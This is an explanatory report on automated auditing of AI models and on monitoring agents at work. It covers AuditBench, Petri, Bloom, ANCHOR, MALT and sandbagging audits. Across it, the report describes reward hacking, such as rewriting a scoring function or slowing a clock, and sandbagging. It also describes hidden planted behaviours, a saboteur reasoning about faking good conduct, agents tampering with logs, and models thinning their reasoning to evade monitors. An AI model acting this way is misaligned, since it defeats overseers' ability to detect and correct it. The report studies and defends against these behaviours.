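Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of targets to answer that question. They trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each show one of 14 behaviours. Some are obvious, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in particular settings, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

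Researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. One method trained the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. The other trained it on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in a model with the same name.

Many of the models then revealed the behaviour when asked, which a model concealing a behaviour might not do. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained them not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method trained a model on replies with the confession edited out. The stricter method also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training give 56 models.

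Training can also make a model more likely to admit to a hidden objective. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a secret objective in its instructions and told it not to reveal it. When questioned, the model denied having one every time. They then trained it on 770 short exchanges in which it answered honestly when asked whether it had just made a factual mistake. After this training, its answers almost perfectly distinguished runs with a secret objective from runs without one, with false admissions in at most 1% of the latter. An auditor could train a copy of a model this way, but an objective acquired in training may be harder to draw out than one the model has just read in its instructions.

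The auditor in AuditBench was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, roughly 19,000 words, and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. This rule is generous, but it suits an auditor whose guesses people will check. Each set of tools got 16 runs on each of the 56 models, or 896 runs per set, which is more than any group of human auditors could do.

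| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent converses with the target | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | The target continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Automated user messages | The target writes what the user would say next | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | The target continues a reply that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
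| Petri transcripts | The agent reads the 50 most suspicious Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Researchers shift the target's activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |

In the automated versions of the three techniques, a second model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. When the agent had to use the techniques by hand, it did no better than with chat alone.

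The auditor's success rate varied widely between targets. Across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even the tools with the best averages in the table therefore barely helped with the hardest targets, which matter most if a future model hides its aims well.

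### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can bring up the right evidence when tested separately but still not help an agent given the tool. They call this the "tool-to-agent gap".

In two thirds of the runs where the agent could do text completion by hand, it never tried. When it could prefill the target's reply, it often used words the target would probably have chosen anyway.

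A tool can also distract the agent from a method that would have worked. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. They found excessive deference to users more often than agents that could only chat with the target (41 of 64 runs against 17), but found a hidden concern for animal welfare less often (37 against 60). Honesty steering did more harm, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those.

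In other cases, the agent has the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion. One target cheated on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. An interpretability tool found features in the target's activations related to the input and output format of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another target grew more excitable over the course of a conversation. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

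Better models may close some of this gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. Haiku 4.5 was not the strongest model available when they ran the tests. Until someone repeats the work with stronger agents, a developer that advertises a new interpretability tool should show that its auditor finds more with the tool than without it.

### Petri for searching, Bloom for measuring

Petri suits a developer that doesn't yet know what to look for. In its first public trial, Anthropic ran it on 14 models with 111 seed instructions and found models deceiving users, undermining oversight and helping with harmful requests. Experiments are also quick to build in Petri. One, on how far models rely on their written reasoning, took more than an afternoon to build by hand and about 15 minutes to rebuild.

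A Petri finding still needs a follow-up test. Some target models, working as agents inside invented companies, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic then changed the scenario so that the company was only dumping clean water into the ocean, and stated in the files that this was harmless. Some models still tried to report it, though less often. They were evidently responding partly to how the story was set up and not just to wrongdoing, so a reader who saw only the first transcripts would have misjudged why they acted.

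The scores depend on which scenarios the researcher chose, and many scenarios have nothing to do with a given behaviour, so the scores don't work as absolute rates. A developer learns more by comparing two models on the same scenarios.

Bloom is for the next stage, when a researcher has a behaviour in mind and wants to know how common it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps. An agent studies a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios likely to bring it out, and plays them through with the target model. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

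Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten models that they had instructed to behave oddly, alongside ordinary versions of the same models. Bloom told the two versions apart in nine of the ten pairs. It failed on the pair where one model had been told to promote itself, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their ranking with those of several judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, reached a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying Claude's mistakes, which probably helped it.

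The choice of auditor can greatly change the result. One of the ten models had instructions to become increasingly enthusiastic. With most auditors, it scored about six points higher than the ordinary model, but with GPT-5 as the auditor it scored only about one point higher. A developer that had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the behaviour was barely present. The choice of auditor also affected Petri, where Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook itself for the target in about 10% of the conversations it audited. Petri's judges also showed some signs of favouring models from their own family.

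### Auditing agents for misuse

Petri and Bloom mostly look for bad behaviour that starts with the model. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) examines what happens when a user wants help with a crime. The agents it tests are command-line agents such as Claude Code, which write and run programs and can work for hours with little supervision.

The researchers took 5,770 written opinions from US criminal cases and used language models to pick out those where a computer would have helped the offender. After further checks, they had 836 tasks based on real crimes. They built their own auditor because ordinary models may refuse to play a determined criminal, and an auditor that gives up early will make the target look safer than it is. The target's email, spreadsheets and cloud services were all simulated, so no real victim was at risk.

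The eight models tested often refused when the auditor asked directly, but all eight gave in under persistent pressure over many turns. Agents that complied often built more than the auditor had requested, including systems for laundering money.

The finding about refusals is more reliable than the estimates of harm, because it is fairly easy to tell from a transcript whether an agent refused. Song and Qi's projected losses, from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, are a model's estimates of what the simulated work could do in the real world, where banks and other people would obstruct it. They also released the framework publicly, which lets developers check their own agents but shows criminals the same methods.

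### What developers claim from automated audits

Anthropic makes the most detailed public use of automated audits. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It publishes audit results in its system cards, the reports that developers release alongside new models. The Claude 4 card described a tendency to drift into spiritual themes, which an auditing agent found and which nobody had deliberately trained into the model. For the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic used auditing agents to examine scheming and self-preservation, among other things.

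Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* cites the audits of four Claude models as evidence that current models are unlikely to sabotage the company. The trial with the three saboteurs supports this only for a model that sabotages openly, and only if a person reads the transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues claim no more than that. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls evaluations like Petri "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

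Other organisations have begun similar work. OpenAI has its own auditor agents. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). UK AISI tested Sonnet 4.5 with an early version of Petri and has since made the tool a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

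Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit, so that people outside the company will trust the results. Outside control of the software should make it harder for any one developer to bias the tests. But Anthropic's own runs of Petri on Claude are still internal evaluations.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Most of the success rates above come from tests on behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into the models. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a fault that develops during months of ordinary training may be spread more thinly across the model.

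One of AuditBench's best results may not carry over to faults that arise naturally. It involved a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, a behaviour that chat alone rarely exposed. When an automated tool had the model write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditing agent followed up on this clue and, on the models with milder concealment training, found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs. But the model wrote those messages because its training data was full of such users, and a natural fault might have no similar set of examples behind it.

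Sheshadri and colleagues respond by planting behaviours in several ways and distrusting any tool that works on only one kind of target. This exposes fragile tools, but the behaviours in all 56 models are still planted. Anthropic's agents have also found behaviours in real models, such as the drift towards spiritual themes. Those discoveries show that auditors can find natural behaviours, but they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

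Some natural faults are no harder to find than planted ones. A model that flatters everyone, for example, will do so in the first conversation, whatever the cause. But when a natural fault is well hidden, success rates from auditing games are more likely to overstate than understate how often an auditor of the same ability would find it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. One of the saboteurs in Anthropic's trial showed this in its chain of thought. When an employee without the authority to do so demanded that it release another AI model outside the company, the saboteur wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, that the request might be a trap, and that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom later. It then refused, so a judge that saw only its actions would have rated its behavior as good.

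Petri gave models many clues that they were being tested. Some scenarios contained messages dated 2024, which a newer model could recognise as out of date. The auditor also imitated human users poorly. It asked nearly six times as many questions per message as real people do and used the word "curious" 233 times as often.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies. Researchers added more background to the seed instructions so that the auditor had less to invent. They also added a second model that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that look implausible. Together, the changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. For a model that remarked on being tested in 20% of conversations, a cut of that size would lower the rate to about 10.5%.

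The measure counts only cases where the model says in its reasoning that it is being tested. Anthropic expects the changes to reduce unspoken suspicion as well but has no firm evidence of how much.

To make the scenarios more realistic, the researchers made the temptations less obvious by placing them later in the conversation and surrounding them with dull material, but some models never noticed them. A model that overlooks an unguarded password file gets the same clean score as one that sees it and leaves it alone, so a person has to check which happened before counting the result as good behaviour.

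An auditor can also build its tests from real system prompts, tool definitions and code. When Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an auditor these materials for its tests of reward hacking, the "realism win rate", which measures how hard it is to tell an audit transcript from a real one, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

This suggests that the less realistic tests for reward hacking had not been badly misleading. It is weaker evidence about a model that deliberately behaves well when it thinks it is being tested. Such a model would have reason to misbehave only when it was fairly sure that nobody was testing it, and most of the improved transcripts were still distinguishable from real work.

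## How does an AI monitor watch agents while they work?

Even a realistic test covers only the situations its designers thought to include, so developers also monitor agents during real work. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the typical monitor is now itself a frontier AI agent (one of the most capable available) and works alongside traditional network security.

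UK AISI's technical primer says monitors should catch honest mistakes as well as unauthorised actions, since an agent with access to a power grid or a bank can do great harm either way. It also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not yet understand their limits well.

### What a monitor can read

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to speed up its payroll program, and the agent copies the salary table to a server outside the company. The agent may have done this to test the program on a faster machine, or because it read a web page with hidden instructions to steal data. A monitor could look for the explanation in five places.

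The record of actions shows the command that copied the salary table and the address it was sent to. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a UK AISI report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, describes monitoring actions alone as a minimum level of oversight. It works when the harmful action is obviously incriminating, as copying salaries to an unknown server probably is. But an agent that deletes an old backup could be tidying up or destroying evidence, and the command is the same in both cases.

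If several agents share the job, their messages may show that one asked another to copy the table. A monitor can read these messages because today's agents communicate and store their memories in text. Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems may store memories as vectors, which are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, or may keep changing their internal settings while in use. A monitor could then see what an agent did but be unable to tell what it had learned earlier.

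The agent's chain of thought is the most likely place to find out why it copied the table. Zack Korman, who runs the monitoring company Embroidery, says that a model's reasoning usually gives the clearest sign that something has gone wrong. Inc. Russia reports that he compared it to malicious software that announces it is malicious.

Experiments partly support him. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. It also tested whether a weak monitor can oversee a stronger agent, as the Etzionis had assumed. The weak monitor did better with more computing time, especially when it could also read the chain of thought. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's answers also helped.

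However, an agent may be misbehaving even if its reasoning looks innocent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes this kind of monitoring as imperfect, like every other known way of overseeing AI, and says it will miss some misbehaviour.

Internal activations exist even when a model writes nothing down, but someone has to interpret them. A network log is easy to read but contains little information. It might show that the agent's machine sent 40 megabytes to an address at 14:02, but not why. If the agent encrypted the data, the log also won't show that it contained salary records.

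### Why written reasoning may become a worse guide

The chain of thought is useful to a monitor partly because models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, but that need is shrinking. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a UK AISI test in which models had to answer mathematics problems without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only those that would take about six. These times are estimates, and solving mathematics problems is different from planning a data theft, but an agent that can do that much thinking without writing it down can leave a lot of its reasoning out of its transcript.

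Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. Researchers measure this by, for example, telling a model to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Early results were reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. An earlier model, told to avoid the term "XOR", noticed that it had used the term and then used it four more times.

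About six months later, new results removed that reassurance. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the model followed such instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.5 Thinking had managed only 1.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. These figures are for shorter reasoning, of 750 to 1,250 tokens, which is easier to control, so they can't be compared directly with the March result, but the increase across the three models is still very large.

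A model that can leave something out of its reasoning when told to may not do so unprompted. But OpenAI also found that Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning once it knew someone was monitoring it. It wrote no reasoning in some of its successful simulated attacks, so a monitor could see only its actions.

Financial Express also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra is harder to monitor, this is weaker evidence of better behaviour than it would be for most models, since some of the drop could come from misconduct that went unflagged.

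Developers worry about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on their model's output. *ИИ начали защищать от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news item, reports that some developers deliberately make summaries of a model's reasoning less clear for this reason. A bank that rents its agents from a developer may therefore have to monitor them by their actions, even if the developer can read their full reasoning.

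Some safety research could have the same effect. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, discusses process supervision, which rewards a model for good reasoning steps as well as good answers. This may make the model safer, but may also teach it to write reasoning that looks good. The brief leaves open whether the possible safety gain is worth that risk.

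The largest change would be a move to "latent reasoning", in which a model does all its thinking in its internal state and writes none of it down. UK AISI found that experts disagree about whether such designs will become standard, and about whether watching actions, together with safeguards such as blocking and reversing them, would be enough to prevent harm. Losing the chain of thought would be a manageable setback if these measures were enough, but otherwise developers would need much stronger evidence that a model is safe before releasing it.

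In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse and warned that some of the decline might go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely measure the properties that monitors rely on. UK AISI then began measuring these properties. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### From a quick check to a decision

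Having a strong model check every action would be simple but expensive. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and a check costs a tenth of a cent with a small model and two cents with a strong one. The strong model would cost $20,000 a day. If the small model instead checks everything and passes the most suspicious 2% to the strong model, the small model costs $1,000 a day and the strong one $400.

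If the strong model then sends people 1,000 cases a day, and each takes two minutes to review, the company needs about 33 hours of human work a day. Most designs therefore have a machine settle all but the most doubtful cases.

Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, launched a product called Watcher in February 2026 that follows this plan. Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* explains that before a coding agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex takes its next action, Watcher runs a fast, general check for risks such as leaking private data or deleting files without permission. Anything suspicious goes to a stronger or more specialised monitor, which can ask a person to approve the action, or reject it and tell the agent why.

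In the payroll case, the first check might flag any transfer to an unfamiliar address. The second monitor could then read the task, find no reason in it to move salary data, and refuse the transfer. Explaining the refusal lets an honest agent find an acceptable way to finish the job, such as testing on invented salaries. If the agent instead tries another outside server, that is some evidence that it isn't honest.

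Layering checks saves money but catches less misconduct. If the first check catches 90% of misconduct and the second correctly confirms 90% of that, the pair catches 81%. The strong model reviews only what the small one flags, so it can't catch what the small one misses. Companies therefore have reason to make the first check sensitive enough to raise many false alarms, as OpenAI does.

The Indian Express reports that METR found several points where monitoring each action can fail: the action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, or escape detection, and a human reviewer may wrongly clear it. Monitors can also be deceived, and outside testers have found gaps in them. monika_j and Hobbhahn say independent evaluators inside a developer should check, among other things, whether monitors run everywhere the developer uses agents and whether they would detect a rogue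 agent.

Instead of blocking a suspicious action, a system can undo it afterward, or discard it and have the model produce another. Undoing works well for an edited file but badly for salary data that has already been sent outside the company.

### Reading the model from inside

Watcher needs only what an agent says and does. Goodfire, another company in the field, looks for evidence in the model's activations. According to Inc. Russia, Goodfire's product Silico runs small classifiers on those activations. Goodfire argues that a model can fake its outward behaviour more easily than its internal state.

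The simplest classifier of this kind is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from a model while it does something they care about, such as lying, and while it does something similar but honest. They then find a set of weights that separates the two groups. When the model is at work, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

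Here each *a* is an activation, each *w* is its weight, and *b* is a constant. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the probe raises an alarm. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds far less computation than having a second model read a transcript.

How well a probe works depends on the examples it was trained on. A probe trained on lies about geography may not respond to an agent that hides a file transfer, and a high score does not show what the lie was about. Taylor and colleagues report that developers have begun to use linear probes for some purposes in real products, but that more advanced methods of reading activations are not yet mature enough for most safety-critical work. They call the whole family of methods a promising backstop. The AuditBench results are another reason for caution, because agents often failed to make good use of interpretability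 tools even when the tools turned up the right clue.

This approach also requires access to the model's activations. A developer can read its own model's activations, and so can anyone who runs an open model on their own machines. A company that uses a closed model over the internet generally can't, so it has to rely on products like Watcher. OpenAI, which has this access, is looking into activation monitoring as an alternative to relying on Astra's visible reasoning.

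### Watching a group of agents

A monitor that watches one agent at a time could miss the kind of collusion Campedelli describes. Suppose three agents help a customer plan a trip. One compares hotels, one summarises reviews and one takes bookings, and all three quietly favour the same overpriced hotel. Only a monitor that follows all three over many trips would detect that they always agree.

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose using a separate "sentinel" to watch the other agents. They argue that an ordinary agent sees only its own part of the conversation, so it can't detect collusion that is visible only across the group. They also argue that making every agent responsible for security would duplicate work and produce uneven results, while a sentinel can apply the same rules to every agent.

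A sentinel may flag a message, remove the dangerous part, block it, or refer it to a person, and it logs its actions. A separate "coordinator" sets the policies and decides on stronger measures, such as revoking an agent's access or quarantining it. This split resembles OpenAI's arrangement with Control Room, although the sentinel here can also block messages itself.

The sentinel's position determines what it can do. It can run beside a single agent and check that agent's messages quickly. It can act as a gateway for every message, which lets it block messages but slows down all the agents. Or it can monitor a copy of all the traffic. Gosmar and Dahl consider this third position the best for noticing collusion because it gives the widest view, but a sentinel there cannot stop a message before the other agents receive it. They suggest combining the three positions.

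They built a prototype of the listener for a travel-planning system with three agents. The prototype had three detectors. The first used four text patterns to find suspicious phrases, the second checked for unusual behaviour such as bursts of messages, and the third was a small language model that read each message, for which they tried Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B. To test the prototype, they used another AI model to write 1,000 messages. Half were innocent, and half contained an attack, such as an attempt to extract data or a hidden instruction meant to override another agent's orders.

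| Detector | Attacks flagged, of 500 | Innocent messages flagged, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 130 | 50 |
| Gemma alone | 419 | 57 |
| Gemma, patterns and behaviour check: any one can flag | 419 | 84 |
| Gemma and patterns: both must agree | 130 | 23 |
| Gemma, with two reliable patterns allowed to flag alone | 419 | 57 |
| Qwen alone | 217 | 11 |
| Qwen, patterns and behaviour check: any one can flag | 276 | 58 |

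The patterns helped Qwen, which was more cautious about flagging messages, but only added false alarms to Gemma's results. Much of Qwen's weakness came from its alarm threshold. Gosmar and Dahl used half the messages to choose a lower threshold and tested it on the other half. On the test half, Qwen's detection rate rose from 39.7% to 68.9%, while its false-positive rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. A company that compares two monitors at their default settings may therefore choose the wrong one.

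The row where both detectors must agree also shows the result of a layered design that sends Gemma only the messages that matched a pattern. This design would miss all 370 attacks that the patterns missed, even though Gemma could recognise most of them. Letting the two most reliable patterns flag messages by themselves, and sending all the rest to Gemma, kept the full detection rate and saved 89 calls to the model.

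On a laptop, the patterns took a fraction of a millisecond per message, while Gemma took more than nine seconds. Gemma's speed is fine for a listener but too slow for a gateway in a live conversation. Faster hardware would shorten the delay.

In a separate test on 100 longer conversations, the behaviour check flagged 40 of the 50 hostile ones but also 25 of the 50 innocent ones. In all 25, someone was legitimately repeating a question. The check counts repetitions but doesn't analyse their content, so Gosmar and Dahl recommend treating its output as a hint for the language model or the coordinator.

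As Gosmar and Dahl state, none of these tests involved collusion, so the best argument for a separate sentinel, that it can see the whole group, remains untested. Their results show that a small language model can recognise many hostile messages written by another language model. Attacks written by people may be harder to recognise, and real traffic would contain far fewer attacks.

### The case for ordinary security tools

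Simon Willison, a technology blogger, would rather depend less on AI monitors. He warns that a malicious agent may try to fool the monitor if it suspects another AI is watching. According to Cadena 3, he prefers detailed logs of what an agent does, which people can analyse with ordinary software. He thinks much of what went wrong at the AI companies in 2026 was poor basic security, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic watched its agents' network traffic closely enough.

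Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, sees little new in the problem. Companies already control which parts of a network each employee can reach, and he would apply the same principles to agents.

Access limits would have stopped the agent in the payroll case without any need to judge its motives. If its account could open the program but not the salary table, it couldn't have copied the salaries. If a firewall had let its machine connect only to a short list of approved addresses, the transfer would have failed, even if the agent had a clever excuse that a language model might accept.

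A real case supports the sceptics. During a UK AISI evaluation with internet access, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, invented identities to influence its maintainer, and then tried to hide what it had done. The post *Rogue AI agents* reports that standard security monitoring caught the agent. Its author researches interpretability, the rival approach, which makes the concession more persuasive.

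Logs have to be out of the agent's reach, though. Chetan Arora points out that in the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into an AI company's systems, about one in five of the agents tried to tamper with their own activity records. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, recommends relying on logs written by the receiving system and checking an agent's account of itself. It also criticises the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA for leaving out identity records, which show which account used which permission. Identity records are especially useful to a company that rents its agents, because the company holds its own access logs even when the vendor keeps the transcript.

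The main reply to Willison and Pennarun is that such tools record events without interpreting intent. Suppose the payroll agent has permission to email the company's accountants, and sends them every employee's medical leave history along with the monthly totals. Nothing in the network log looks wrong, because the destination is on the approved list and the account had the right to open both files. A monitor that reads the task and the email could detect that nobody needed the medical records. Arora lists this kind of misuse, in which an agent uses an authorised tool for an unintended purpose, among the things that current monitoring is likely to miss. Another is an agent whose access grows gradually until it can do far more than anyone approved. An access log would contain every step of that growth, but a person or program would still have to check whether the total access suits the job.

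AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* agrees that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. But it says companies can't simply apply 30-year-old security practice to agents, and it expects control to keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest in it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, adds that detection has fallen behind since the incidents, while AI companies have concentrated on locking down their systems.

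As the sceptics argue, a company should first turn whatever it can state as a fixed rule into an access limit, because a limit works whether or not anyone understands the agent. An AI monitor is worth adding for conduct that is acceptable in some contexts but not others, and it is harder to fool if it also reads the logs Willison wants. If the payroll agent's transcript mentions only program files but the database's own log shows that the agent's account opened the salary table, the monitor can report the mismatch without guessing what the agent was thinking.

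## How much misconduct do AI monitors catch, and how often are they wrong?

To measure a monitor's error rates, researchers need transcripts in which they already know which agents misbehaved. METR (2025) built such a collection, MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), and released part of it publicly. METR had begun using language models to check its own tests for cheating and had no reliable way to tell how well they detected it.

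### What is in MALT

MALT contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 tasks, mostly in software and research. METR uses these tasks to measure what models can do, so it collected the kinds of misconduct that distort test results, mainly reward hacking and sandbagging.

| Kind of transcript | Number | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Natural reward hacking | 103 | METR found it in existing runs |
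| Other natural behaviour, such as giving up early | 81 | METR found it in existing runs |
| Behaviour resembling sandbagging | 1,505 | METR instructed a model to produce it |
| Benign, reviewed | 1,014 | A person read the transcript |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | METR neither found nor requested misconduct |

Some transcripts have several labels, so the rows add up to slightly more than the total. METR estimates that 6% of the "presumed benign" labels are wrong. That would be nearly 500 transcripts, far more than all the natural misconduct in the collection. METR therefore tested its monitors only on transcripts that a person had reviewed.

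METR looked for natural reward hacking by checking for suspicious scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using a model to help sort transcripts. A person then reviewed each case. In one, an agent had to make a training script run faster while still training a model, but it skipped the training and submitted a link to the reference model as its result.

This search method favours conspicuous cheating. MALT probably excludes most hacks that raised the score only a little and left no telltale words in the transcript, so monitors may catch a larger share of the reward hacking in MALT than of reward hacking in general.

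METR also looked for natural sandbagging and found none, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to misbehave without revealing this in its code or answers. In some cases METR told the model to imitate a weaker one, and in others to sabotage only certain kinds of task. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it was "supposed to sabotage" the task, which would have made the misbehavior trivial for a monitor to detect. METR therefore had another model edit such phrases into statements of the agent's own intention, such as "I want to sabotage". It put the reasoning from ordinary runs through the same process so that monitors couldn't identify sabotage from traces of editing.

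The edited transcripts may still be easier for a monitor than a real case, because a model that underperformed of its own accord might never write down its intention to do so.

### What the first monitors caught

METR's monitors were language models with simple instructions. The software cut each long transcript into pieces and repeated the first five messages with every piece, so that the monitor's input always included the task. The monitor then gave a score from 0 to 10 and a reason.

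METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during a typical evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR also reports AUROC, which does not depend on the alarm threshold. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

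GPT-5 did best overall. Monitors built on Claude did rather poorly, but METR suspects its instructions, which it had not adapted to each model.

In these results, METR compared misconduct only with entirely benign runs. Real work also includes odd but permitted actions, such as an agent trying every possible password on a file because its user has forgotten the right one. A monitor that handles clear cases well might still flag many of these permitted actions.

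Monitors got worse at detecting sandbagging when METR hid the agents' reasoning from them, but they were about equally good at detecting reward hacking. Reward hacking has to appear somewhere in the agent's code, while sandbagging can look just like an honest mistake. The evidence on reward hacking is weak, however, because METR had few reward-hacking runs with visible reasoning.

METR also had a model rewrite the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer, in a mixture of languages, or full of irrelevant asides, and the monitors did about as well as before. This is mildly reassuring about reasoning that becomes hard to read, but not about models that leave their intentions out of their reasoning altogether, which newer models are increasingly able to do.

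Some of the misses were clear mistakes. One agent, assigned to speed up a calculation, replaced the computer's clock with one that ran a thousand times too slowly so that the scoring program would record a much shorter time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers. A reviewer who read only that explanation would have become more confident in a false result, so people who check a monitor need to read some of the transcripts it has cleared.

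### The 2026 rerun

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) is a pilot that reran METR's tests a year later. It used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also studied, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its instructions were close to METR's to make the results comparable.

Andy Hall is a political economist at Stanford whose Hoover Institution profile lists no post at Anthropic. According to the profile, Anthropic trained and evaluated Opus 4.8 using a test he built of whether models resist authoritarian requests. That connection is relevant when comparing the auditors in the pilot, because Opus 4.8 is one of them.

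At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, and gives a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

METR had reported only 87% on reward hacking for its best monitor, which was also GPT-5. The difference might come from the choice of transcripts, the model's settings or the exact threshold. MALT also has only about a hundred natural cases, so a few borderline ones can move the rate by several points. A score of 95% rather than 90% on MALT is therefore not a good reason for a company to choose one monitor over another.

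In one case, every auditor caught the o3 model cheating. METR had asked o3 to build a system that solves programming contest problems in the language Rust. The model found that it shared a software library with the grader and changed the scoring function so that every submission would pass. It wrote in its chain of thought that the official scorer would now treat every answer as correct.

Hall and Thompson report that the auditors missed trickier cases, and OpenTools likewise describes the misses as subtle. This pattern is more worrying than random error, because an agent that learns a subtle method the monitor always misses can keep using it. A monitor that missed a random 2% of cheating would soon catch an agent that cheated repeatedly.

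Two of Anthropic's newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have got them to comply, but they didn't change the instructions because they wanted to keep the comparison fair. If a company uses such a model as its monitor and treats a refusal as "no problem found", it may miss the most serious misconduct, since a transcript about breaking into a computer is more likely to trigger a refusal than one about formatting a spreadsheet.

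The pilot also includes a second dataset, which covers risky actions agents took for users "in the wild". It fills an important gap, because every transcript in MALT comes from a test task. An agent working for a real user may face vaguer instructions and unwritten permissions, and reviewers may disagree about whether it did anything wrong.

### Why the sandbagging figure is less secure

The 80% detection rate for sandbagging comes from tests in which METR told a model to sandbag, and the model often wrote about doing so. METR says people should probably not rely on reading transcripts to catch real sandbagging, which might look just like a weaker model doing its best.

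*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a harder test, in which one team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning that they underperformed under certain conditions. Another team tried to identify the sandbaggers by questioning the models, examining their internal activations or training them further, but could not do so reliably. Methods based only on behaviour failed when a sandbagger imitated a weaker model well. Linear probes showed more promise, but simple ones could also be misled.

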